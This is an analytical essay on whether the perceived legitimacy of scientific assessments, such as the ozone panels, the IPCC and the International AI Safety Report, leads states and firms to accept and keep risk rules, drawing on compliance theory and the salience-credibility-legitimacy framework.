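# Whether the legitimacy of scientific assessments makes states and firms accept and keep risk rules

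## What is a scientific assessment, and what would it mean for one to cause compliance?

A scientific assessment is a formal, public effort to gather and judge existing knowledge about a problem in a form useful to the people who must decide what to do about it. Governments have commissioned assessments of ozone depletion, acid rain, climate change and fish stocks, and more recently of advanced AI, often just before or during negotiations over rules. They do so partly because they hope an assessment's legitimacy will encourage compliance. States and firms that think the experts worked fairly and took their concerns into account may be more willing to accept rules based on the report and to keep them.

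The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, provides an example of a scientific report followed by a rule. The original treaty required a freeze and later a 50% cut in the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In November 1989 a working group of the treaty's parties met in Geneva and merged the reports of four expert panels into the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) *Synthesis Report* (1989). The panels concluded that even if every country kept to the 1987 limits, chlorine in the atmosphere, then about 3 parts per billion, would at least double or triple during the next century. The Antarctic ozone hole had opened at only 1.5 to 2 parts per billion. The panels also judged it technically feasible to cut the five controlled CFCs and carbon tetrachloride by at least 95% by the year 2000. In June 1990 the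 parties met in London and agreed to phase out the CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (1999) sets the findings and the decisions side by side.

The report came before the rule, but that is very little evidence that it caused the rule. Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years and to convene expert panels at least a year beforehand, so a report would come before each major decision even if no delegate read it. According to UNEP, engineers also identified ways to clean electronics without CFCs between 1987 and 1990 and showed that spray cans could work without them, so stricter rules were getting cheaper to follow.

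### What counts as an assessment

Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define assessments as formal efforts "to assemble selected knowledge" and make it publicly available in a form intended to be useful for decision making.

"Formal" means organised enough that an outsider can fairly easily identify the products, the participants and the authority behind them. A loose consensus among specialists does not qualify, however influential. "Selected knowledge" leaves open which kinds of expertise the assessment draws on and how much of the field it covers. "Publicly available" excludes technical advice for a decision maker's private use. Clark and colleagues exclude such advice because earlier comparative research had led them to suspect that very different factors decide whether public and private advice has influence. For example,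 a minister may believe a confidential briefing because she trusts the adviser, whereas a public report has to be credible to readers who may not trust each other.

"Intended to be useful" describes only the aim, so a report that every government ignores is still an assessment. A definition that included only useful reports would decide in advance whether assessments have influence. The "decision makers" include companies, research laboratories and campaign groups as well as governments, so a firm can be an audience in its own right.

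An assessment is not always easy to distinguish from original research, because the definition lets an assessment include new research. The 1989 ozone findings, for example, drew partly on a reanalysis of thirty-one years of ground-based measurements. The two differ mostly in purpose. Researchers publish a paper to report a result to other researchers, while assessment writers tell decision makers how far they can rely on a whole body of results.

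A technical standard is easier to distinguish from an assessment because it specifies how someone must build, test or run a thing, and a firm can conform to it or fail to. An assessment's findings impose no such requirements. The panel's judgement that a 95% cut was feasible did not oblige any company to cut anything. The obligation to cut came from the treaty and the national laws that put it into effect.

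Assessment bodies differ considerably in how closely they are tied to the governments that use their work. The ozone panels are tied very closely, because the parties to the Montreal Protocol convene them and set their composition and terms of reference. By 1999 the three panels, on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics, had produced 60 reports. The technology committees included experts from industry, government and academia.

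The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization set up in 1988, assesses research on climate change, its effects and possible responses. Scientists write its reports, and governments approve each report's summary for policymakers line by line.

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but it is not based on a treaty. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, with advice from experts nominated by some thirty governments and several international organisations. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025. The UN General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report for governments to discuss at the UN.

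### From a finding to a tighter rule

Clark and colleagues started from the idea that an assessment has influence when governments and others adopt different policies, and behave differently, than they would have without it. They then widened the idea to include changes in people's beliefs and goals, in institutions and in how participants frame an issue, because effects can be indirect and slow to appear. The wider definition suits the history of environmental policy but is too broad for a question about compliance, since an assessment could change how everyone talks about a danger without changing how any factory operates. At least four links connect a finding to a lasting change in conduct, and each needs its own evidence.

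1. An audience accepts the finding. Official statements, votes to endorse a text and negotiators' use of the same figures all bear on this. The 1989 ozone synthesis is fairly good evidence of acceptance, since the parties' own working group put it together, but it is evidence of nothing further along.
2. The audience accepts an obligation based on the finding. A ratification shows that a state took on a legal obligation, and a published pledge shows that a firm took on a voluntary one. Neither shows why. For that one needs the negotiating record, or a comparison between states that trusted the report and otherwise similar states that did not.
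3. The audience complies. Production figures, emissions measurements and inspections bear on this link. They too are silent about motive, and a fall in emissions may only reflect a recession.
4. The audience accepts tighter obligations when the science changes. Here one needs at least two rounds of findings and rules, and preferably a match between a particular finding and a particular control. Methyl bromide, a pesticide gas, is a case of the right kind: scientists identified it as a significant ozone depleter between the London meeting of 1990 and the Copenhagen meeting of 1992, and at Copenhagen the parties brought it under control.

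These links do not always hold in practice. A government can believe a finding and still refuse the obligation because the costs would fall on its own industry. It can also sign for the sake of aid or market access while doubting the science. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) mentions states that join human rights agreements to appease some constituency, with little intention of carrying them out. Compliance is behaviour that matches an obligation, so a regime can fail despite perfect compliance if the obligation is inadequate. The paper gives the example of the International Whaling Convention, whose members kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed.

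### Three accounts of why states comply

The oldest account explains compliance by interest and enforcement. Machiavelli held that a prudent ruler should not keep his word when doing so would harm him. Contemporary realists, the school of international relations that descends from this view, also count the value of reciprocity and of a reputation for reliability, but they still treat compliance as a calculation of gains and losses. If a state would gain by cheating, someone has to remove that gain. On this account, an assessment matters if it changes what a state expects to gain or lose. The 1989 ozone synthesis contained an estimate that each 1% loss of ozone would eventually leave 100,000 more people worldwide blind from cataracts, and a government that believes this may want controls out of self-interest. The fairness of the assessment process then matters only to the extent that it makes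 the estimate believable.

The international lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states seldom violate a treaty on purpose. More often the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the social and economic changes that the treaty calls for take time. Any state has the capacity to refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, for example, but to cut sulphur dioxide by 30% a government must reduce emissions from power stations and drivers, which means passing laws, writing regulations, and finding and paying inspectors. On this account, an assessment can help states comply by making the rule more precise, or by showing which reductions are feasible and who will need assistance.

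Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally tend to comply with treaties. They argue that nobody can statistically verify either this assumption or the realist claim that states comply only when it suits them. They prefer their own assumption because it is more useful to people who draft treaties and have to live under them.

The third account attributes compliance to fairness. Thomas Franck's *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988) opens with the puzzle that most states obey international rules much of the time although hardly anyone enforces them. He answers that fair rules attract voluntary compliance, an argument he develops further in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* (1995). For him, fairness has two components, legitimacy and distributive justice, which can conflict. A rule has legitimacy when people believe that it was made and is applied through what he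 calls "right process". He lists four indicators: determinacy (the text has a clear meaning), symbolic validation (roughly, the outward signs of authority), coherence (like cases are treated alike) and adherence (the rule fits within the wider system of rules about rule-making).

Franck's account is hard to apply to scientific reports. His first indicator overlaps with the ambiguity that worries Chayes and Chayes. He contrasts a 1958 definition of the continental shelf, which extended as far as anyone could exploit the seabed and so in a sense set no limit, with the detailed distances and depths of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention. If states comply better with the clearer rule, both accounts predicted it, so that evidence would not favor either one. A more serious difficulty is that Franck's legitimacy belongs to a rule and the process that produced it, whereas an assessment's legitimacy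 belongs to the report. Diplomats can base a lopsided treaty on a fair report. For a fair assessment to produce compliance in Franck's way, its fairness has to transfer to the rule, and someone has to show that it does. Franck also relies on a study of why people in American communities obey the law, and foreign ministries may not behave as individuals do.

### The problem of shallow commitments

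High compliance with a treaty that follows an assessment may not mean that either the assessment or the treaty succeeded. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain why in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* States choose which treaties to make and rarely spend years negotiating agreements they expect to break, so high compliance may only show that they promised what they would have done anyway.

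Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75% of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district without cuts, and counts few mistakes in either. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Downs and colleagues use the term "depth of cooperation" for the treaty equivalent of musical difficulty, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

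Depth matters because deeper treaties are harder to sustain. One can write the standard reasoning from repeated games as

G(d) ≤ L(d) × (δ + δ² + … + δ^T)

where d is the depth of the treaty, G the one-time gain from cheating, L the benefit of cooperation that the cheat loses in each period of punishment, T the number of such periods, and δ the discount on the future. States keep the treaty while the inequality holds. As the treaty gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. In the example that Downs and colleagues work through, two states start with tariffs of 100% and δ is 0.95. A 5% reduction needs only two periods of punishment to hold. With punishment that never ends, the deepest reduction the two can sustain is about 37%.

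If this is right, we should expect undemanding treaties to show good compliance with little enforcement, and that record offers little guidance about demanding ones. Downs and colleagues count the Montreal Protocol among the undemanding treaties. They point out that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification, and they cite economists who concluded that the treaty recorded reductions polluters were already prepared to make. They also dispute the idea that breaches are mostly innocent. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, for example, Japan built the cruiser *Atago* 20% larger than it had announced, which is hard to attribute to ambiguous drafting.

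Nobody observes what a state would have done without a treaty, so Downs and colleagues propose estimating it from the state's position at signing or from the earlier trend, and they admit that both estimates are crude. They also concede that their argument loses its force if situations in which states are tempted to cheat are less common in regulation than game theorists suppose. Some arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are possible counterexamples because they made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement, although the collapse of the Soviet system makes them hard to interpret.

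An assessment can be influential even if the resulting treaty is shallow. Downs and colleagues compare outcomes with and without the treaty, but judging an assessment's influence requires comparing outcomes with and without the report. A government might read the ozone findings, decide that CFCs are blinding its own citizens, and resolve to cut them whatever its neighbours do. The treaty it then signs is shallow, because the government would have made the cuts anyway, but the report changed its conduct. If its firms had instead already found a cheaper solvent, the treaty would be just as shallow and the compliance figures would look the same, but the report would have had no effect.

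The effect of legitimacy is even harder to isolate. A report can change behaviour because its findings are alarming and well supported, whatever its readers think of the procedure. To find out whether fairness made a difference, one would need to compare audiences that saw the same findings and were otherwise alike, but judged the process differently. Clark and colleagues found that audiences do differ in how they judge the same assessment. However, such audiences usually differ in other ways too, and a government with a lot to lose from a rule has a strong incentive to call the report behind it unfair.

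## What makes an assessment salient, credible and legitimate?

Clark and colleagues' study was part of the Global Environmental Assessment project, in which a Harvard-led team spent about five years comparing assessments of problems such as climate change, acid rain, biodiversity loss and water shortage. The team wanted to know why some assessments changed what governments and farmers did while others had little apparent effect. At first they expected the answer to lie mostly in the reports' content and in the ties between their writers and users. They were especially interested in how institutions make their findings believable.

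Midway through, the team changed its mind about two things. In almost every case, influence seemed to come from the long process around the report, in which scientists, officials and others gather data, argue and learn from each other, so the report itself was the wrong thing to study. The team also decided that, besides getting the science right, an assessment had to strike its audiences as relevant and fairly done. It then sent its authors back to their cases to look more systematically at whether audiences found the assessments relevant, credible and fair.

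The framework was developed from the cases, so the same cases cannot also test it. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this and say their aim was to state propositions that later scholars could test.

### The three attributes

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) introduces the attributes with a story that begins with one scientist advising one official. Salience is a problem because the two work in different institutions and what interests the scientist may have no bearing on the official's decisions, so the advice will probably be irrelevant unless they talk. Credibility becomes a problem when a second scientist gives conflicting advice and the official has to decide whom to believe. Legitimacy becomes a problem when a second official with different interests joins, because it then matters who chose the question, whose concerns the experts investigated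 and which policy options they examined.

**Salience** is relevance to a choice the audience faces. An assessment can lack it by addressing the wrong question, working at the wrong scale, or arriving too early or too late. A farmer deciding when to plant needs to know when the rains will start, so a forecast of the season's total rainfall is not much help. Cash and colleagues give the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s as an example of an assessment that lacked salience. Its main intended audience was the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the treaty on conserving species and ecosystems. They had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it, which they could do without doubting the science.

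**Credibility** is whether the audience finds an assessment scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It covers both the sources and the facts and causal explanations they put forward. Cash and colleagues offer no equally clear case of an assessment that failed on credibility alone, perhaps because scientists guard against that failure first. Suppose a fisheries agency consults every port and estimates exactly the number the fleet needs, but the survey ship's nets turn out to have been set up incorrectly. The estimate would be legitimate and salient, but nobody would believe it.

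**Legitimacy** is the audience's belief that the process was unbiased and procedurally fair, and that it considered the audience's values, concerns and circumstances. The paper's best example is the cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador. Before the northern cod stock collapsed, government scientists estimated its size partly from the catch rates of the offshore fleet. They had no comparable way to include the falling catches of inshore fishermen. The inshore fishermen's advocates also disputed the numbers, but Cash and colleagues interpret their main complaint as one about fairness, because the assessors had listened to only one side of the industry. The falling inshore catches were also evidence that the stock was in trouble, so the unfair procedure probably made the science worse.

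The definition of legitimacy has broadened over time. *Crafting Usable Knowledge for Sustainable Development* (Clark, van Kerkhoff and colleagues, 2016) calls for creating knowledge in ways that can empower its users to shape their own futures. This is much more demanding than fair treatment, since a government might agree that the assessors considered its evidence fairly and still have no more control over its future than before. For treaties and pledges, the older, narrower meaning of fair treatment is more useful because researchers can look for it in what governments and firms say about the procedure.

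### Who is judging, and how

Salience, credibility and legitimacy are judgements people make about an assessment, so the same report can be credible to one reader and not to another. Cash and colleagues illustrate this with the High Plains Aquifer, the body of groundwater under much of the US Great Plains. State officials may find the state geological survey's work credible because the survey employs the state's best geologists and submits its work to peer review, while a local landowner may think those geologists don't understand conditions on his land. Officials may also consider a state water plan highly relevant because it shows how to share water across the state, while the landowner finds nothing in it about his own concerns.

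Few audiences can check the science themselves. Cash and colleagues observe that audiences often judge credibility by proxy. They ask whether science or vested interests seem to have driven the process, whether people they regard as experts took part, and whether the organisation has been right before. Research on decision making described by Clark and colleagues helps to explain why. Officials have limited time and attention, so they rely on rules of thumb and settle for decisions that are good enough. For example, a minister with an hour to read a 300-page report may find the list of authors more useful than the methods.

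Authorship is also one of the main things people consider when they judge an assessment's legitimacy. They look at who took part, who did not, and how the organisers chose. A government that finds none of its own scientists among the participants may conclude that the assessors overlooked its circumstances and that they probably got something wrong. Judgements of credibility and legitimacy will therefore often rise or fall together, although the two are defined separately.

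Different audiences also rely on different proxies. Clark, van Kerkhoff and colleagues warn researchers that degrees, grants and peer-reviewed publications may count for little where people trust knowledge because of personal connections, customary status or a local champion's support. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on eruption warnings, the project's later work found that scientists and officials have different norms about reliable evidence, convincing argument and fair procedure.

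People are more inclined to judge information salient, credible or legitimate when others already do. If so, one respected government could sway many other audiences by endorsing or denouncing an assessment early.

### The threshold claim

In this framework, strength in one of the three attributes (salience, credibility and legitimacy) can partly make up for weakness in another. But if an audience judges any of the three to be below some minimum, the assessment will not influence that audience.

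Cash and colleagues argue that efforts to connect knowledge to action work only if multiple audiences at once find them sufficiently salient, credible and legitimate. They say a system that falls below the threshold for any of these attributes is "likely to be ineffective", and they advise balancing gains on one attribute against losses on another so long as none drops below its threshold. Clark and colleagues add that reaching all three thresholds appeared necessary for influence but not sufficient, since an audience may still find action too costly.

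If *s*, *c* and *l* are one audience's scores for salience, credibility and legitimacy, and the minimum is the same number *f* for each, the condition is

min(*s*, *c*, *l*) ≥ *f*

Suppose reports are scored from 0 to 10 on salience, credibility and legitimacy, with a threshold of 5 for each. Report A scores 8 for salience, 9 for credibility and 3 for legitimacy, an average of about 6.7. Report B scores 6 on all three. If influence depended on the average, Report A would have more. Under the threshold claim, only Report B has any influence, because Report A's legitimacy score is below 5.

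The organisers of Report A would gain no influence by hiring even better scientists to raise its credibility from 9 to 10. Suppose they instead open up the process, which raises legitimacy from 3 to 5 but lowers credibility from 9 to 6 because some readers now suspect political interference. Salience stays at 8, so the average falls to about 6.3, but the report can now have influence.

Averages mislead in another way when a report has more than one audience. The table below shows two governments' scores for the same report, again with a floor of 5.

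| | Salience | Credibility | Legitimacy | Can the report influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government whose scientists led the work | 8 | 8 | 7 | Yes |
| Government with no scientists involved | 7 | 6 | 3 | No |
| Average of the two | 7.5 | 7 | 5 | – |

The two governments' average scores reach the floor on every attribute, yet one government ignores the assessment, and a treaty that needs both may fail as a result. The organisers might respond by inviting authors whom that government nominates. If this raises its legitimacy score from 3 to 6 and lowers the other government's credibility score from 8 to 6, both scores are above the floor. If the other government's credibility score had started at 6, the same two-point loss would have taken it down to 4, and the organisers would have gained one government's acceptance but lost the other's.

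The numbers are only an illustration, because nobody in the project found an actual threshold. Cash and colleagues say that thresholds exist, wherever they may be, and that they can differ between issues and change over time. This makes the claim hard to refute, because if a government ignores a report, an analyst can always say afterwards that the report must have fallen below one of the thresholds.

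The abstract of *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the journal article that presented the team's framework to a wider scientific readership, makes the milder claim that efforts to put science to use are more likely to be effective when they enhance all three attributes simultaneously. That would be true even if no attribute had a minimum level and every improvement helped a little. The stronger version has remained in use, however. *From regional climate models to usable information*, for example, treats climate information as usable when it is salient enough, credible enough and legitimate enough.

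### Trade-offs

It is hard to reach the minimum level of salience, credibility and legitimacy all at once, because efforts to raise one can affect the others. Cash and colleagues found that measures to raise one attribute often lower another, and sometimes raise it, depending on how the organisers carry them out.

The organisers of an assessment could recruit as authors either the scientists with the strongest publication records or people whom the various audiences trust, even though some of them have less expertise. Limiting participation to established experts protects credibility among scientists but excludes decision makers, sceptics and researchers outside the mainstream, who may well call the process unfair. But wider participation lets critics say that politics has tainted the science.

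Salience, credibility and legitimacy can also rise together. When the organisers of an assessment run mostly by rich countries bring in scientists from developing countries, the new participants may know things that the others had missed, which improves the science. They may also raise questions that matter to their own governments, and those governments may then feel that the report is partly theirs. But adding people can lower legitimacy if some audiences think the new participants should not be involved. Campaign groups might see an oil company's participation as proof that industry has captured the assessment, although leaving oil companies out might convince an oil-exporting government that the assessment is biased.

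Certainty and relevance also conflict. Scientists can usually speak most confidently about narrow questions that many people have studied, whereas officials tend to want to know about costs, particular regions and the next few years. Scientists who stick to what they know best risk being irrelevant, but if they answer the officials' questions, their answers will be less certain, and opponents of the likely policy will point to the uncertainty. Keeping officials away while the scientists choose the questions protects credibility but damages salience, because nobody in the room knows what the users need.

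Plant breeders in conventional international programmes, for example, were wary of involving farmers because they feared losing control over standardised trials, and with it their scientific credibility. Their greenhouse research was sound, but the resulting crops did not suit local conditions and lacked qualities that farmers wanted, such as taste and storage life. Farmers had no part in the process and did not regard it as legitimate either. The international maize and wheat centre in Mexico, CIMMYT, responded by trying several ways of dividing the work, from breeding by scientists alone to sharing every stage with farmers. When Cash and colleagues wrote, it was too early to tell which worked.

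### In-house or independent?

Organisers must also decide how close an assessment should be to the body that will use it to make a decision. Embeddedness is the degree to which that body controls the assessment, for example by paying the staff, choosing the authors, setting the questions or approving the text.

Based on their research on North Atlantic fisheries, Cash and colleagues propose as a general rule that managers are more likely to find scientists' work salient, credible and legitimate when their relationship with the scientists is more direct. Other audiences may react in the opposite way, particularly if they distrust the managers. Canada's advisory committee on Atlantic fish stocks was highly embedded in the Department of Fisheries and Oceans. Inshore fishermen thought that politics drove the department's decisions, and in the late 1980s and early 1990s they accused the committee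 of the same. The department later adopted a more open process with a wider range of participants. Preliminary interviews suggested that this improved legitimacy and credibility, although such interviews cannot show whether anyone fished differently as a result.

How independent an assessment should be depends on which audience its organisers most need to persuade. More independence is not always better, because embedded scientists know what the managers have to decide, and the managers are likely to read what they write. A fully independent panel has to learn this in some other way, and if it does not, it may end up like the Global Biodiversity Assessment. An international regime usually has more than one audience to persuade. The secretariat and the governments that run the process may be satisfied with an assessment they closely control, but a rival government or a regulated firm may dismiss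 it for that reason.

### Links between scientists and users

The project's proposed solution to this dilemma is to connect scientists and users without letting either side control the other. Cash and colleagues call a body that does this a "boundary organisation". Ideally it is accountable to both sides. It involves users when scientists choose questions, keeps them out of technical judgements, and translates each side's language for the other.

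Their most detailed example is a groundwater model in southwest Nebraska. Farmers and water managers chose the questions, such as how fast the aquifer would shrink if the district capped pumping, or what would happen if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal scientists contributed modelling skills and a network of peer reviewers, university researchers added economics and agronomy, and local technicians measured the wells. The manager of the local water district and the county extension agent, a kind of travelling adviser to farmers, brokered the work. A locally elected board hires and can fire the manager, who must also follow state regulations. The extension agent answers to both a local board and a university department. Because both sides could hold the brokers to account, neither had much reason to think they were working for the other.

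Some water districts in Texas had no such connections. By the late 1990s their managers saw a need to limit pumping, but they lacked credible and relevant information to persuade their voters or to choose between kinds of regulation, and they began to build the missing relationships. The contrast suggests that these connections matter, though the Texas and Nebraska districts surely differed in other ways, including how willing their farmers already were to accept limits.

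The Pacific ENSO Applications Center works in a similar way across a much larger area. Founded in 1994, it helps Hawaii, Guam and other US-affiliated islands use forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall. It depends on a US federal agency for funding and on local managers for cooperation, which they can withdraw if its forecasts aren't useful. It uses local rainfall and streamflow data, so the forecasts concern rivers and hillsides that the managers know. Southern Africa had no equivalent body. A research institute in New York did some of the same work, but it struggled as a foreign organisation, and farmers often received forecasts late or did not know how to interpret them.

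Clark and colleagues included cases such as irrigation districts and island water managers partly because they allow close comparison, and they present the aquifer study as an analogy for international settings. But treaty negotiations are very different from these cases. A county agent can meet the same farmers for twenty years and earn their trust, while diplomats change posts and their governments may benefit from a continuing dispute over the science. The closest international example in the 2002 paper is the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, founded in 1902, which advises nineteen governments on fish stocks. It has held regular dialogue meetings in which fisheries managers and scientists review the research programme and the form of the advice. Even so, Cash and colleagues note that there was little evidence of a significant decline in overfishing in most national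 waters two decades after coastal states took control of them.

### Provision for learning

Nobody knows where the thresholds are, so organisers will often misjudge them. Repeating an assessment gives them a chance to correct the mistake. The Nebraska effort began in the 1970s and let in new participants as new concerns arose, such as water quality and large hog farms. The Council for the Exploration of the Sea repeatedly revised its procedures over its first hundred years and made its decision-making bodies more democratic.

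After a few rounds of assessment, audiences can also check whether the scientists' earlier predictions came true, which is better evidence than a proxy, and credibility can rise or fall with the results. This only helps if assessors are willing to admit errors. Clark, van Kerkhoff and colleagues therefore want research organisations to reward people for recognising a failure instead of punishing them.

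How much assessors learn is less clear. Clark and colleagues found some evidence that assessors can improve with practice, but list this among their more speculative conclusions, each of which rests on only one or two cases.

### How the balance shifts over time

Cash and colleagues think the relative importance of the three attributes changes as an issue develops. Their example is the US National Assessment, a federal study of how climate change would affect the country. Its organisers first had regional groups of stakeholders help decide what the study should cover, to make it more relevant and legitimate. A more selective group of experts then carried out the analysis, to strengthen its credibility.

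This order has a plausible explanation. When a danger is new, most governments and firms do not think it is their problem and have not agreed on what the question is, so sound answers to other people's questions will not persuade them to act. Later, when negotiators are discussing particular limits, the companies that would bear the costs have good reason to pay experts to check every number, and weaknesses that nobody noticed at the beginning can become decisive. Concerns about legitimacy persist and may even grow, because a government that tolerated being excluded from a scientific assessment may object when that assessment becomes the basis for its obligations.

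The IPCC's founders gave priority to credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants. Participants from developing countries soon began to question why the process included so few of their scientists and perspectives.

Salience can also change for reasons unrelated to the assessors. One of the project's studies attributed the growing influence of acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe over time largely to changes in the broader political context, and much less to changes in the assessments. Crediting a report's new influence to better procedures therefore requires first ruling out a change in political context.

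### A legitimate report, a legitimate regime and legal consent

A fair report can lead to an unfair treaty, as the difficulty with Franck's account showed. The legitimacy of an assessment concerns how the experts gathered and weighed the evidence. The legitimacy of a regime concerns how its members made the rules and apply them, including how they divide the burdens. Legal consent is a formal act, usually ratification, by which a state binds itself. A state can consent whatever its officials think of the science or the rules.

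Suppose three countries fish the same stock of herring. Their scientists jointly estimate that the fleets can safely catch 100,000 tonnes a year, and all three governments think the work was fair. The negotiators then divide the catch according to past landings, which gives most of it to the two countries with large fleets. The third country considers this division unjust, so it regards the assessment as legitimate but not the regime. It may ratify the agreement anyway because it needs to sell fish to its neighbours. It would then have legally consented to a regime it regards as illegitimate.

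The negotiators might instead agree on equal shares by a procedure that everyone accepts, but rely on a 100,000-tonne estimate that one country's laboratory produced without showing the others its data. The regime may then be legitimate while the assessment is not. The other two countries might obey the limit because they respect the agreement, even though they doubt the estimate. If all three governments regard both the estimate and the shares as fair, but one cannot get the agreement through its parliament, both kinds of legitimacy are present but legal consent is missing. Finally, the three countries might trust the estimate but never negotiate, in which case there is a legitimate assessment and no regime.

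Even Cash and colleagues, who developed the framework, do not always distinguish an assessment's legitimacy from a regime's. In their aquifer example, they illustrate legitimacy with the state's pumping regulations, which officials consider legitimate because the state owns the water and landowners reject because they had no say in them. The landowners are objecting to who made the rule, and they could do so while agreeing with every measurement in the geological survey.

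## How well has the three-part framework been tested?

Researchers have tested the framework only lightly. In most of the later studies, local officials rated a piece of research or described what they look for in research, and none of the studies recorded whether a state or firm kept an obligation. There is weak evidence that officials respond more to research they consider legitimate, and it comes from settings where people had much less reason to distrust each other than treaty negotiators do.

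### The original case studies

Clark and colleagues thought existing theories offered no specific hypotheses about when science influences policy, so they worked inductively from case studies and left the testing to later scholars. Others have been less cautious, including Oliver and Pearce, whose *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?* cites the project's work for the statement that the perceived salience, credibility and legitimacy of evidence "determine whether it is used".

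The most informative of the book's nine case studies compare different responses to similar information, which holds the science roughly constant. Anthony Patt asked why some farmers in Zimbabwe used El Niño and rainfall forecasts when deciding what to plant and others did not. Liliana Andonova compared how people in Poland and Bulgaria responded to assessments commissioned by the European Union and the World Bank, and she attributed the differences to how the assessors worked, from collecting data to producing the final reports. However, Poland and Bulgaria differed in many other ways, and a comparison of two countries can't rule out all of those differences as explanations.

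Two of the nine studies mostly credit political changes outside the assessments. Wendy Torrance reached this conclusion when she asked why a 1985 climate assessment, produced at Villach in Austria, transformed the debate when earlier ones had failed to. Stacy VanDeveer reached the same conclusion in the acid rain study. Political change may have worked by making the reports salient, but if so, the organisers had little control over one of the three attributes they were supposed to manage.

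Few of the cases show an assessment changing policy directly. Frank Biermann found that global assessments of climate change and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries. Susanne Moser found that projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on coastal policy in Maine and Hawaii, although they contributed to gradual changes in how people there dealt with the issue.

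Those slower changes count as influence under the project's broad definition, even if developers kept building along the same beaches. Noelle Selin's chapter comes closer than most to the question of compliance because it concerns negotiations over binding rules. She examined why European and North American air pollution assessments had so much influence on global talks about persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that break down very slowly. Her chapter provides evidence about the terms governments negotiated, but not about whether they later kept to them.

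### Fifteen conservation decisions

Posner, McKenzie and Ricketts tested the three attributes against each other in *Policy impacts of ecosystem services knowledge* (2016). Ecosystem services are the benefits people get from nature, such as clean water and protection from storms. They studied 15 regional cases from around the world in which researchers had used the same modelling tool, InVEST, to inform planning. Some cases led to new coastal preservation laws or stronger protection for species, and others had much less effect. The data came from surveys of decision makers and from experts who reviewed the cases.

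Posner and colleagues found that legitimacy was associated with impact more often than credibility or salience was. The University of Vermont, where two of the researchers worked, reports in *Why does some research lead to changes in public policy* that engagement with stakeholders predicted impact better than perceived credibility did. This engagement ranged from emails and phone calls to group meetings. When researchers met landowners, conservation groups or businesses, decision makers were more likely to see the results as unbiased and representing several perspectives.

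This result is the most direct support for the idea that legitimacy matters. Every team used the same tool, so differences in the basic method are unlikely to explain why some cases had more impact. But using the same tool also makes the comparison with credibility less fair. If all 15 studies were about equally sound, credibility could explain little of the difference in their impact, even if it matters. The result doesn't show that a legitimate but shoddy report would have much impact.

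Fifteen cases are also very few, which makes it hard to rank the attributes. If, hypothetically, legitimacy ratings had a correlation of 0.6 with impact, which most social scientists would consider strong, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.85. If credibility had a correlation of 0.3, its interval would run from about −0.25 to 0.70. These intervals overlap so much that credibility could easily be more important than legitimacy.

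The direction of cause and effect is uncertain too. A decision maker who used a study to pass a popular law may later remember the process as fair, and one who was already keen to act may have agreed to more meetings. Reviews by outside experts help with errors in measuring impact, but they don't solve this problem. One of the three authors was also affiliated with the Natural Capital Project, which supplied the cases.

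The study also cannot establish whether thresholds exist. If legitimacy has a threshold, increasing legitimacy should make little difference until it reaches that level and then a large difference, provided that salience and credibility are already high enough. If there is no threshold, each increase should help a little. Legitimacy would be associated with impact in both cases, and a researcher would need far more than 15 cases to distinguish them.

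I expect the finding to carry over best to similar settings, where researchers can meet most of the people affected and those people broadly want a workable plan.

Some governments in a treaty negotiation may gain from delay, and most of the firms and citizens who would bear the costs will never meet an author of the report.

### What policymakers say they look for

Another way to test the framework is to ask officials what they want from research. In *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, Dunn and Laing (2017) drew on more than seventy interviews with policymakers in the urban water sector. CRELE is a common acronym for the framework, with "relevance" in place of salience. Dunn and Laing concluded that the framework was a poor guide to what their interviewees cared about, and proposed applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead.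 By their own account, this list includes relevance twice. The interviews therefore support the importance of salience, but credibility and legitimacy were much lower priorities for the interviewees.

The best reply is that people tend not to mention what they can take for granted. If water officials mostly read competent work from sources they know, they have little reason to bring up credibility or fairness, even if they would ignore a report that lacked either. A government reading a report by a rival's scientists has much more reason to raise both. This reply may well be right, but then interviews like these can hardly count against the claim that an assessment needs a minimum of credibility and fairness to have influence, whatever the officials say.

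Tangney (2017), in *What use is CRELE?*, instead argues that evidence of this kind should not alone decide a framework's worth, and that the alternative list would be dangerous to adopt. He thinks the older framework, despite its flaws and ambiguities, directs attention to the right priorities for using evidence in public decisions. This is a reasonable defence of credibility and legitimacy as standards, because an official in a hurry may prefer a convenient report to a sound one, and we might not want researchers to oblige. But whether legitimacy leads to compliance is a question of prediction, and his argument does little to defend the framework as a prediction of what officials will do.

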